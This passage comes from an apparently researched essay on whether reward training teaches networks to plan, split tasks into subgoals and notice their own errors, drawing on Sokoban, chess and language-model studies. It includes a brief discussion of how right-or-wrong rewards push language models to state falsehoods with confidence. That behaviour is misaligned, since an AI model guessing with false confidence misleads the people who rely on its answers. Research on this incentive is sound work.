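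The researchers mainly used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted which way the next box to leave it would move, or that no box would leave it. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. The correct answers depended on the network's later moves, so the researchers could record them only after the level ended.

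Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Each of the simpler probes had only 160 adjustable numbers and read the memory at a single square, so it could hardly have worked out a plan by itself. Similar probes trained on the raw picture of the board did far worse. Widening the view to a three-by-three patch helped the probes on the raw picture a lot but barely helped those on the memory. The network seems to store the planned move for each square at that square.

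Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on hard levels. Their box probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also used it to score plans during pacing, on a combined measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100. Plans scored 51 when a pacing cycle began, against 68 at comparable moments outside cycles. The plans then improved by 0.96 points a step during cycles, compared with 0.60 elsewhere.

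The planned pushes, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow from one round to the next, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, until the two ends met. Computer scientists call a search from both ends bidirectional, and it is often faster than a search from one end. Bush and colleagues compare the network's method to a parallel bidirectional search because it updates every square simultaneously and can extend several routes at once, whereas standard search programs extend one route at a time.

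The routes also change before the player acts on them. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to a target. But the box would have blocked the corridor, so the player could not have got past it to push it the rest of the way. After a few more rounds, the arrows followed a longer route that worked. In another level, the planned routes for two boxes ended at the same target. One box could not reach any other target, and the network then changed the other box's route.

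Bush and colleagues also changed the board in the middle of a level. When they put a wall across a planned route, the arrows re-formed around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels. The researchers suggest that the network may treat a completed route as settled. If so, it would replace a blocked route more reliably than it would switch to a shorter one.

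These examples come from boards the researchers designed, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the probes' accuracy rose steadily during five forced pauses, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation.

### Changing the plan

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the stored plans to test whether they affect behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and confirmed that the network normally took the short one. Then they added the pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route.

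| Plan edited | Layer | Success with trained probe's pattern | Success with random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Player's route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Player's route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits had a large effect, but the levels were simple and not very varied. Each set of 200 was made from 25 designs by reflecting and rotating them. The random patterns also gave uneven results, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points.

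Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise edit at 24,000 points from hard levels. Editing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49 per cent of the time. Many of the failed edits would have sent the box in a direction that jammed it. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious jam. Edits to the player's own route succeeded only 7 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent by the second measure.

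The network's plan therefore seems to consist mainly of box routes. Bush and colleagues reached a similar view because most of the mistakes they saw concerned how the player would walk between pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that when they stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed and followed a better one, which a network that only replayed a stored sequence could not have done.

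Bush and colleagues also tested when these plans appear. They saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well the probes could read its plans and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved when given five extra steps. Both measures rose together, and the extra steps became reliably useful only once the probes could read the plans well. This fits Taufeeque and colleagues' finding that most of the gain appears within 70 million training steps. Many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that the plans cause the gain, but the edits make that explanation more likely.

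### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning mechanism in the FAR.AI network. They divided its memory into 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Researchers can therefore read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

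The researchers tested this by deleting what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Deleting it from the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while deleting it from the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also deleted it from 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the rate by 41.3 per cent.

A route starts with high numbers next to the boxes and targets. Small patterns of weights then extend it one square at a time, with separate patterns for extending routes forward from boxes and backward from targets. The patterns that continue straight are stronger than those that turn, so a route usually turns only when it cannot continue straight. Walls produce negative numbers. When a route runs into a wall, the same weights carry these numbers back along the route, which deletes its last few steps and lets another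 route grow in their place. When two routes lead away from the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. Cutting the connections between the competing channels left both routes active.

These weights amount to part of a world model, since they encode where a box ends up when the player pushes it. Richens and colleagues left open whether a capable agent uses such information, but this network uses it to build its routes. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report that removing the negative numbers made the network ignore a wall. This is close to erasing a street closure from the map-reader's map and seeing the route change.

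Taufeeque and colleagues have changed their view of whether the network searches. In 2024, they concluded with low confidence that it does not, if searching means generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They had found no number that represented a plan's value, and the gain from extra time was unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search program, has to examine. In 2025, they treated the strength of a route's numbers as something like its value, and called the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a network that has itself learned to search.

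This is a loose sense of value. Training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the network's numbers for a long route are no weaker than those for a short one. The network never compares the routes' lengths. It usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers could exploit this timing to make it take the longer one. Within Sokoban, this counts as search under John Wentworth's broad definition but not under the stricter one from 2024.

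The mechanism also has limits that a textbook search program wouldn't have. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final stage so that it could play on larger boards. It then solved 64 of 484 levels in which both sides were longer than ten squares. On simple zigzag levels it succeeded up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 on, however much extra time it had. The later work suggests that it failed because it couldn't keep long routes stable. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 helped it do so, and it then solved a 40 by 40 level. The account is incomplete, since 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation. Most of the analysis concerns one trained network, although the main features also appeared in four others.

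### Chess moves and rhymes

Researchers have found shorter plans in two better-known kinds of network. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a network with a tree search. They examined the network alone, as it chose a move in a single pass. In positions with one clearly best line, a probe of the network's activations could identify the player's best next move after the opponent's reply with 92 per cent accuracy. Disturbing the activations on the square where that later move would land often made the network choose a worse current move.

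Leela's network learns largely by predicting the moves that the program's tree search prefers in self-play games. The reward for winning therefore affects the network partly through an engineered planner. The result shows that a network can learn to look ahead in a single pass, but not that reward would have produced this without the search.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", they found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a "green" feature, it wrote a different line that led up to "green". The planned ending therefore influenced the words that came before it.

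Claude 3.5 Haiku could have learned to plan rhymes entirely by imitation, because before its training with reward it learned to predict human verse, which is full of rhymes that the poet chose in advance. To separate the effects of imitation and reward, researchers would need to run the same test on the model before and after its reward training. The Sokoban networks started without any human examples, so they are the better evidence that reward can produce planning, even though the puzzle is much further from what people use AI for.

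### Telling a planner from a bundle of habits

A large set of heuristics could pass many of these tests. It might handle new levels well, and if its behaviour is regular enough, a probe could predict its later moves from the features that trigger them. Even a successful edit shows only that the stored information affects behaviour. A better test of means-end reasoning is to change one predicted consequence and see whether the choice changes accordingly, preferably in a situation that training did not cover.

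| Study | Main source of training | Future steps found inside | Edits change behaviour | Predicted consequences change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues | Reward | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Bush and colleagues | Reward | Yes | Usually, on simple levels | Yes, in chosen examples |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Reward | Yes, up to 50 steps ahead | About half the time for boxes, on hard levels | Some plans change, cause unclear |
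| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Reward | Yes | 86% of the time for boxes | Yes, for walls |
| Jenner and colleagues | Imitating a tree search | Yes, two turns ahead | Yes | Partly |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Imitating text, then further training | Yes, one line ahead | Yes | Partly |

The Sokoban network comes closest to passing. It drops a route because the route runs into a wall, and it ignores the wall when researchers remove the signal that represents the wall. The mechanism consists entirely of local rules, such as "continue straight on unless there is a wall", but together these rules assemble a whole route before the first push and take it apart if it fails. A planner can therefore be built out of heuristics, so it is not a strict alternative to Ivan Vendrov's "diffuse bundle of heuristics".

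However, the network is a narrow planner. The weights that researchers have identified in it only connect boxes to targets, whereas the map-reader can use the same map for any destination. When Bush and colleagues showed the network boards with no player, where no plan could be carried out, it still formed routes from boxes to targets. On some of these boards the plan later faded, and they could not explain why. The routes seem to form whenever boxes and targets are present, so they are poor evidence that the network has finishing the level as a goal in any richer sense.

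Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and preliminary signs in a network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general environment. They compare the revised routes with the self-correction in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reward. But a written plan may differ from the computation that produces the answer. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

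## When does it pay to break a problem into subgoals?

The Sokoban network plans a separate route for each box, so it breaks a level into parts. This could earn more reward by making the search smaller. Suppose a task takes 12 steps and offers 3 choices at each step. There are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible sequences, and a search with no other information may have to check all of them. Given one situation that a successful sequence passes through after six steps, the search can first find a way to that midpoint and then a way from there to the goal. Each half has only $3^6 = 729$ sequences.

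| Known midpoints | Legs | Steps in each leg | Sequences to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 | 531,441 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1,458 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| 11 | 12 | 1 | 36 |

Without a midpoint, the searcher may have to try each of the 729 first halves with each of the 729 second halves. Once the midpoint is fixed, any first half that reaches it will work with any second half that starts there, so the searcher has to try at most 729 + 729 halves instead of 729 × 729 combinations. With $b$ choices per step, $d$ steps and $k$ equal legs, the number of sequences to search falls from $b^d$ to $k\,b^{d/k}$.

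### Paying for the midpoint

The table doesn't count the work of finding the midpoints. A searcher that guesses a midpoint and tests it by searching both halves tries 1,458 sequences per guess, so the saving is gone after about 364 guesses. If it can reject every wrong midpoint after searching only the first half, the limit rises to about 728.

Three midpoints save more searching but are harder to guess. With only 17 candidates for each of the three positions, there are 4,913 combinations, and testing them all takes 530,604 sequences, almost as many as searching the whole task. The searcher can do much better by testing each of the 612 possible legs once and remembering the result, which takes 16,524 sequences.

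The searcher doesn't need to guess a midpoint if it can also work backwards from the goal. With three possible previous steps at each point, it can list 729 sequences from each end and look for a situation that appears in both lists. That makes 1,458 sequences in total, the same as if it had known the midpoint in advance. The Sokoban network does something similar when it extends routes from boxes and targets until they meet. But this method takes memory, and the goal has to be definite enough to work back from, so it wouldn't work for a goal like writing a good novel.

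Counting sequences also overstates how much decomposition reduces the search when many sequences lead to the same place. On a large open street grid, only 313 junctions lie within 12 blocks of the driver, and breadth-first search checks each of them once. Going through a midpoint six blocks away means searching two areas of 85 junctions, or 170 in total. One wrong guess about the midpoint adds another 170, bringing the total to 340, which is more than searching directly requires.

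Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, made the cost of planning part of the definition of a good subgoal. Suppose you want to walk from work to the post office, a trip you rarely make. Going by way of a café you know may be a slight detour, but it could save you a lot of thought. Correa and colleagues score a leg from place $s$ to subgoal $z$ as

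$$R_{\text{Alg}}(s,z)=\sum_{\pi,t}P_{\text{Alg}}(\pi,t\mid s,z)\,\bigl[R(\pi)-t\bigr]$$

- $\pi$ is the route that the search finds (not a policy here), and $R(\pi)$ is minus the number of places on it.
- $t$ is how long the search runs.
- $P_{\text{Alg}}$ is the probability that a given search method finds that route in that time.

A direct route of 10 places that takes 30 units of search scores −40. A detour of 12 places that takes 14 units scores −26, so the detour is better. The score for a trip is the sum of the scores for its legs, and the value of a set of subgoals is the average score over all the trips a person might have to make. So the café is a good subgoal only if it helps with enough different trips.

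The best subgoals also depend on how the planner searches. In a small grid, Correa and colleagues found that a midpoint reduced the work for breadth-first search and for a search that gradually increases its depth. It increased the work for a random walk, because the walk often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint. So a network early in training might gain nothing from a subgoal that would help it later.

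Finding the best set of subgoals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task directly. Decomposition is therefore worthwhile when the same subgoals serve many tasks, or when good ones can be guessed with little computation. A network that trains on thousands of Sokoban levels is well placed to meet both conditions, since what it learns about useful intermediate positions on one level can reduce the computation it needs on the next.

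### Where people put their subgoals

One way to choose subgoals with little computation is to use betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. Correa and colleagues compared it with several theories of subgoal choice in an experiment with 806 people. Each person learned one of 30 maps of eight places, shown as icons in random order around a circle so that distance on the screen did not indicate distance on the map. People made 30 trips between places that were not neighbours. During a trip they saw only the connections from their current place, but they occasionally saw the whole map between trips. Afterwards they answered questions about which place they would visit on the way, which they would set as a subgoal, and which they would choose for instant teleportation.

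Among the theories that derive subgoals from their purpose, the one that best predicted people's choices counted the computation needed to search to gradually increasing depths. Betweenness centrality predicted the choices even better. Its predictions are close to that theory's and take far less work to compute, so people may use something like it as a shortcut. The researchers had added short trips to make people visit less central places more often. Counts of past visits predicted the choices less well than either the theory or betweenness centrality, so familiarity alone doesn't explain them.

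The link with what people did is weaker. People who chose subgoals more often took somewhat shorter routes, but the correlation was only −0.29. When several routes were equally short, people took one through the subgoal they later named 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent for a random choice among those routes. The instructions also suggested that subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they would set any unprompted.

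### Routines with a start and a stop

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the standard formal version of a subgoal routine in reinforcement learning, called an option. An option consists of a set of situations in which the agent may start the routine, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each situation. An option for opening a door could start wherever there is a door, reach for the knob and turn it, and stop when the door is open. Single moves count as options that last one step, and an option can select other options.

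Sutton and colleagues tested options in a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. Each move went in the intended direction two times out of three and otherwise in one of the other three directions. The agent also had eight ready-made options, two in each room, one for walking to each exit. The planning method started with the value of the goal and worked outwards. Each round of calculation extended the known values by one square with single moves and by a room with the hallway options. With those options, two rounds were enough for a complete and optimal policy.

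The goal in that test was a hallway, which suited the options because they only ever led to hallways. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not complete the plan. A planner that also had single moves took two rounds to get from the goal to the nearest hallway, then went room by room, and had nearly correct values everywhere after four rounds. They warn that extra options can also slow planning by giving the planner more to consider.

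Sutton and colleagues also studied when an agent should abandon a routine, or option. An agent walking to a hallway can compare, at every step, the value of continuing with the value of switching to something else. If switching is worth more, it can interrupt the option, so it treats the hallway as a means and drops it when it no longer helps. They prove that this improves on always finishing the option.

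### One procedure for every subproblem

Each hallway option leads to one fixed place, so going anywhere else requires another routine. John Wentworth considers a procedure that takes the destination as an input. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco or Sacramento, and from there to Seattle. These smaller problems have the same form as the original, so the procedure can call itself with new start and end points. A procedure with Seattle built in can't do this because it can't look for a route to Sacramento.

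From this, Wentworth argues that training should favour a single procedure that accepts any goal, if breaking problems up raises reward and the single procedure is a more compact way of doing so than a separate routine for each subgoal. The procedure could then also be given goals that never came up in training. Wentworth suggests that researchers could find this procedure inside a network and replace the goal of its outermost call, while still letting it set its own subgoals.

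As evidence that such procedures exist, he points out that people have one. Over a couple of years, one of his colleagues had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad before Christmas. The colleague had done most of these things only once and still managed reasonably well.

The Sokoban network is a useful check on this argument because its method works for any box and any target, but only for connecting boxes to targets. Recursion requires a procedure that also works on the subproblems it creates, and in Sokoban those subproblems are very similar. The argument is therefore stronger for work such as running an office, where one job leads to subproblems about money, transport and other people's calendars.

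In an exchange with Wentworth, one critic objected that search takes a lot of computation and that the main difficulty is thinking of good plans. If a system considered ten plans that all served its old goal, changing the goal it used to pick among them would not help much. The critic accepted that this objection doesn't clearly apply to a system that calls one procedure on its own subproblems, but still expected trained systems to be mostly tuned to their domains, with search in a minor role. Wentworth thinks that most people spend most of their time reusing answers they already have.

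Language models have learned to follow instructions, so they already accept almost any goal that someone can put into words. Their ability to take on new goals is therefore weak evidence that reward taught them a recursive search.

### Rules of thumb from dropped constraints

A general procedure still needs guidance about which subproblems to try. Wentworth argues that it can generate its own heuristics by relaxing the problem. It ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution to guide the search as it restores the constraints. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first consider only their calendar. If they have only two free slots this week, they can rule out most plans before thinking about which shop to choose or how to keep the frozen food cold.

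Suppose a driver wants to reach a junction four blocks east and three blocks north in a town with some closed streets. If no streets were closed, the trip would be seven blocks. Closures can only make it longer, so seven is a minimum. Now suppose the driver has already found a route of 11 blocks and is considering another that, after five blocks, is still seven blocks from the junction even ignoring closures. That route would take at least 12 blocks, so the driver can discard it without working out the rest.

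The same calculation works for any destination in the town, because it depends on the street grid. Wentworth expects most good heuristics to carry over between goals in this way, because the constraints on a person's plans, such as time, money and the laws of physics, stay much the same whether the person is planning a holiday or a meeting. In a town with a river and two bridges, "decide which bridge to use first" helps with every trip across the river. The bridges also have high betweenness centrality, like the places people tended to choose in Correa and colleagues' experiment.

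Convergent instrumental subgoals fit the same pattern, since they help with many different goals in one environment. A system can also store its solutions to subproblems that keep coming up. For example, a person who often needs money benefits from remembering how to get it.

Some heuristics don't transfer to a new goal. "Never push a box into a corner" is good advice in Sokoban unless the corner is a target, and it is irrelevant if the player only wants to walk to the exit. The critic argued that training a network on only one goal strongly favors heuristics with that goal built in. Whether a network's heuristics depend mainly on the environment therefore depends on its training as well. Training it to reach many different goals in one environment is much more likely to produce heuristics that work for all of them.

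### Subgoals that undo each other

Working on one subgoal as if the others didn't exist is also a relaxation, and it can fail badly. The classic example is the Sussman anomaly. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The obvious subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C".

A planner that completes one subgoal before working on the other has to undo the first one, whichever it chooses. If it starts with "A on B", it has to take A off again to move B. If it starts with "B on C", A ends up under both other blocks. The best plan starts on "A on B" by moving C to the table, switches to the other subgoal by putting B on C, and then finishes the first by putting A on B.

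| Plan | Moves | Reward for the finished tower | With 0.1 added for each correct placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between subgoals | 3 | 0.865 | 1.065 |
| "A on B" first | 5 | 0.775 | 1.075 |
| "B on C" first | 7 | 0.685 | 1.085 |

The third column uses the reward formula from DoorKey with a limit of 20 moves, and it ranks the plans correctly. The last column adds a bonus of 0.1 every time A lands on B or B lands on C. This reverses the ranking, because the worse plans undo correct placements and earn the bonus again. The Sokoban reward avoids this problem by subtracting a point whenever a box leaves a target.

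The calculation for the 12-step task assumed that the midpoint described the whole situation, so how the first half was solved could not affect the second. "A on B" doesn't specify where C is. A planner can avoid this problem by choosing better subgoals. If it clears A first and then builds the tower from the bottom, it never has to undo anything. In Sokoban, the same mistake may be impossible to undo, because a box on the nearest target can block the only corridor to the others. The network's pauses before a first push may therefore help partly by giving it time to detect conflicts between subgoals.

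### What reward teaches language models

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models learn to separate planning from routine work when trained for reward on maths problems. They looked for phrases that guide a solution but contain no calculation, such as "let's try a different approach". To find these automatically, they collected runs of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted words in these phrases as planning and all other words as execution.

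One study of eight models, some of which also handled images, describes two overlapping phases of training. At first the models quickly became more confident in the words they used to carry out routine steps. A single slip in arithmetic can ruin an answer, so training strongly favors getting these steps right. After that, the models used increasingly varied planning phrases while their solutions grew longer and more accurate. In stronger models the first phase was short or absent.

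Wang and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4o, sort failed solutions by cause. Planning and strategy errors fell more during training than other errors. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the other errors did not fall.

These results fit the idea that reward improves planning, but a model can use a greater variety of planning phrases without breaking problems into subgoals. Some of the phrases are for drawing a conclusion, trying an alternative or returning to an earlier point, none of which requires a subgoal. Common phrases may also be weak evidence of the computation behind them. Removing 30 per cent of the phrases at random left the trends looking the same, so the result doesn't depend on a few of them, but this test doesn't show what the phrases do.

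A second experiment comes closer to testing their effect. The usual training method, GRPO, compares each solution's score with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem, and gives every word in a solution the same credit. Wang and colleagues' variant, HICRA, raises the credit for planning words by a fifth of its size, whether it is positive or negative. If a good solution's credit is 0.5, its planning words get 0.6, and if a bad solution's credit is −0.5, they get −0.4, so training discourages them less.

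| Model and test | Before reward training | GRPO | HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 47.7 | 60.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Olympiad | 72.4 | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, Math500 | 63.8 | 83.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Minerva | 20.9 | 27.2 | 25.8 |

HICRA improved most scores but did little for the Llama model. Wang and colleagues also tried encouraging variety in every word on one model. This made solutions longer but not consistently more accurate, so variety alone does not explain the gains. The experiment is fair evidence that the planning phrases matter for success, though it can't show that they matter because they split the problem into parts.

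Wang and colleagues think that training with reward rediscovers this structure rather than invents it, because the models had already learned from large numbers of human solutions.

### Learned or imposed

Software around a language model can also break a problem into subgoals. A program might tell the model to list subtasks, start a fresh copy of the model on each one, and combine the answers. The system then breaks problems into parts even if training never strengthened that habit in the model. Sutton and colleagues' hallway options are similar. The researchers chose the hallways and wrote the routines, and the agent only learned or calculated when to use them.

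Sokoban is a mixed case, since the designers chose which subgoals to reward but the network learned the routes.

Developers now also train models to decide when to hand part of a job to a copy. This is literal recursion, since the same weights receive a subproblem as a new goal. Delegation can help because each copy starts with a fresh context and several copies can work at once. But a copy gets only the information about the job that its instructions contain, so a model that writes poor instructions may do worse than if it had worked alone.

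Bad instructions can keep a model from learning to delegate. Suppose a model succeeds on 40 per cent of jobs alone, on 55 per cent when it delegates with good instructions, and on 20 per cent when it delegates with bad ones. If a quarter of its instructions are good, delegating succeeds only about 29 per cent of the time, so training on the final result discourages it. Delegating beats working alone only once about 57 per cent of the instructions are good, and the model may stop delegating before then. A developer could prevent this with a temporary bonus for delegating. While the bonus lasts, frequent delegation shows only that the bonus works. If the model goes on delegating long after the bonus ends, training on the final result is a more likely reason.

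Even then, a model might delegate every job out of habit. A better test is to give it both short and long jobs without telling it to split them. A three-step task with three choices at each step has only 27 sequences to check, so writing instructions for a copy would probably take more work than it saved. A model that has learned when decomposition helps should do the short job itself and divide the long one, whereas a program that always lists subtasks will divide both.

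## When does reward favour noticing one's own confusion?

A policy can make several choices about its own thinking, including whether to divide a job. Suppose a language model is calculating the length of a fence and gets −4 metres. It can carry on, check its last few lines, look up the formula, try another method, or stop and report that it has no answer. These are choices about how to think, and the aim is still to find the length.

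A model can check its answers without metacognition. It might reread every answer before submitting it, out of fixed habit, whereas a model with metacognition rereads more often when it is more likely to be wrong. Reward could strengthen the habit without the self-monitoring, so we need to work out how much each increases reward.

### What another thought is worth

Between 1988 and 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published work giving a general rule for such choices. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the agent's decision, minus what the agent loses by spending time on it. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a reposted paper from 1990, applies the rule to game-playing programs. The program keeps doing whichever computation has the highest value until none has a positive value, then makes the move that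 looks best.

Suppose the best move so far has an estimated value of $\alpha$, and the program could look further into a different move. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of the estimate $x$ that the other move will have afterwards, the expected benefit of looking is

$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x-\alpha)\,dx.$$

Only values above $\alpha$ count, because otherwise the program sticks with its first choice. Suppose the first move is worth 0.6, and further analysis has a one-in-five chance of raising the estimate for the second move to 0.9 and otherwise lowers it to 0.4. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the analysis is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than that. If it could raise the estimate only to 0.58, it would be worth nothing, however much the program learned. By this rule, clearing up confusion is worthwhile only when it could change what the agent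 does.

Russell tested the method in the board game Othello against a standard program that searched six moves deep. His program examined about 76,000 positions, while the standard program examined 4.6 million. His program also won six of the eight games, but eight games are too few to show which program played better.

Working out the value of a computation also takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out that perfectly rational agents cannot exist in any non-trivial environment, because choosing an action requires computation. The same applies to choosing what to think about, and finding the best way to divide thinking time is provably hard even in some simple cases. A trained policy can avoid much of this computation by using a heuristic. If training has linked a negative length with a high chance of error, the policy only has to detect the negative length and go back.

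### Checking everything, or only the hard problems

Suppose half the problems a model gets are hard and half are easy. A check raises its success rate from 0.6 to 0.9 on the hard ones, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on the easy ones. If a right answer earns 1 and each check costs 0.05, never checking earns 0.785 on average, always checking earns 0.89, and checking only the hard problems earns 0.91. The cost of a check changes how much it helps to know which problems are hard:

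| Cost of a check | Never check | Always check | Check only hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.785 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 0.785 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 0.15 | 0.785 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.785 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

With a penalty of 0.05 per check, checking everything adds 0.105 to the average reward, and knowing which problems are hard adds only another 0.02. The reward therefore favours the habit of checking much more strongly than it favours self-monitoring. Self-monitoring also has to be quite accurate to improve on checking everything, because skipping a check on a hard problem lowers the expected reward by 0.25, while an unnecessary check on an easy one lowers it by only 0.04. A model that never checks an easy problem but overlooks more than 16 per cent of the hard ones does worse than a model that checks everything.

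Knowing which problems are hard helps most when the reward lost by checking is nearly as large as the reward gained on average, as in the third row. Many reward schemes for language models don't penalise thinking until the model reaches a length limit. They favour long reasoning on easy and hard problems alike, so the model has little reason to learn to tell them apart. A penalty for each extra word would give it a reason to do so.

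The Sokoban network did lose reward for every step, and its pauses fit the rule fairly well, since they tended to begin when its plans were poor. The network needn't be estimating its own reliability to pause at these points, because an unfinished route might produce no strong signal to push a box.

### Why long tasks raise the stakes

If each step of a 100-step task is 99 per cent reliable and one error ruins the result, the task succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. If the model catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, each step is effectively 99.9 per cent reliable and the task succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

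| Steps | Success without repairs | Success with nine in ten errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

If success earns a reward of 1, catching errors raises the expected reward by 0.09 on the ten-step task and by 0.54 on the 100-step task. On the 1,000-step task, a model that doesn't repair its errors succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, so training on the final result can hardly begin unless the model already catches some of its errors or someone rewards partial progress.

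Selective checking also matters more in long tasks. Checking all 100 steps raises expected reward only if the penalty for each check is less than about 0.005. If the same total risk came from ten steps that the model could recognise, checking just those steps would be worthwhile even with a penalty ten times as large per check. Reward therefore favours stronger self-monitoring in long tasks with a few risky steps, provided that thinking carries some penalty.

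This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can repair them. A box in a corner cannot be moved out, so noticing the mistake afterwards doesn't help. A misunderstanding that causes an error may also keep the model from finding that error when it checks.

### When guessing pays

So far the model has used its doubts to improve its answer. It could also report them, and reward can discourage this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $c$, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has probability $q$ of being right expects $q - (1-q)c$ from giving it, which is positive only if

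$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50 per cent confident. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75 per cent, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90 per cent. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason language models confidently state falsehoods. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on a test with no penalty for wrong answers, guessing scores slightly more on average than "I don't know". With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose 0.99 points on average.

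Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine of them marked answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. A test result affects a model's weights only if developers train on similar scores or keep the versions that do best. But the usual reward for maths and coding problems also gives no credit for admitting ignorance, and training on it changes the weights directly.

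They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75 per cent confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, while a correct answer earns 1 and declining earns 0. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 per cent confident should then answer when the threshold is 50 per cent, gaining 0.2 points on average, and decline when it is 75 per cent, since answering would lose 0.6 on average. If the threshold varied from problem to problem, neither always answering nor always declining would do well. Training on such problems would reward a model for comparing its own confidence with a stated number, which is much closer to metacognition than a habit of checking.

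When a reward doesn't penalise wrong answers, a model gains nothing by admitting doubt, but it can still gain by noticing it. If it has a 30 per cent chance of being right and more work would raise this to 60 per cent, noticing the doubt and doing the work doubles its expected reward. *Know What You Know (2026)* makes the stronger claim that the mismatch between a model's uncertainty and a right-or-wrong reward keeps the model from learning how uncertainty should guide its reasoning. That seems too strong for a model that can go back and check, although it may well learn this slowly from such a reward.

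### Unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact, such as the weight of a dog whose medicine is prescribed per kilogram. The paper also made maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. It measured how often each model declined to give a definite answer when it should have. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time.

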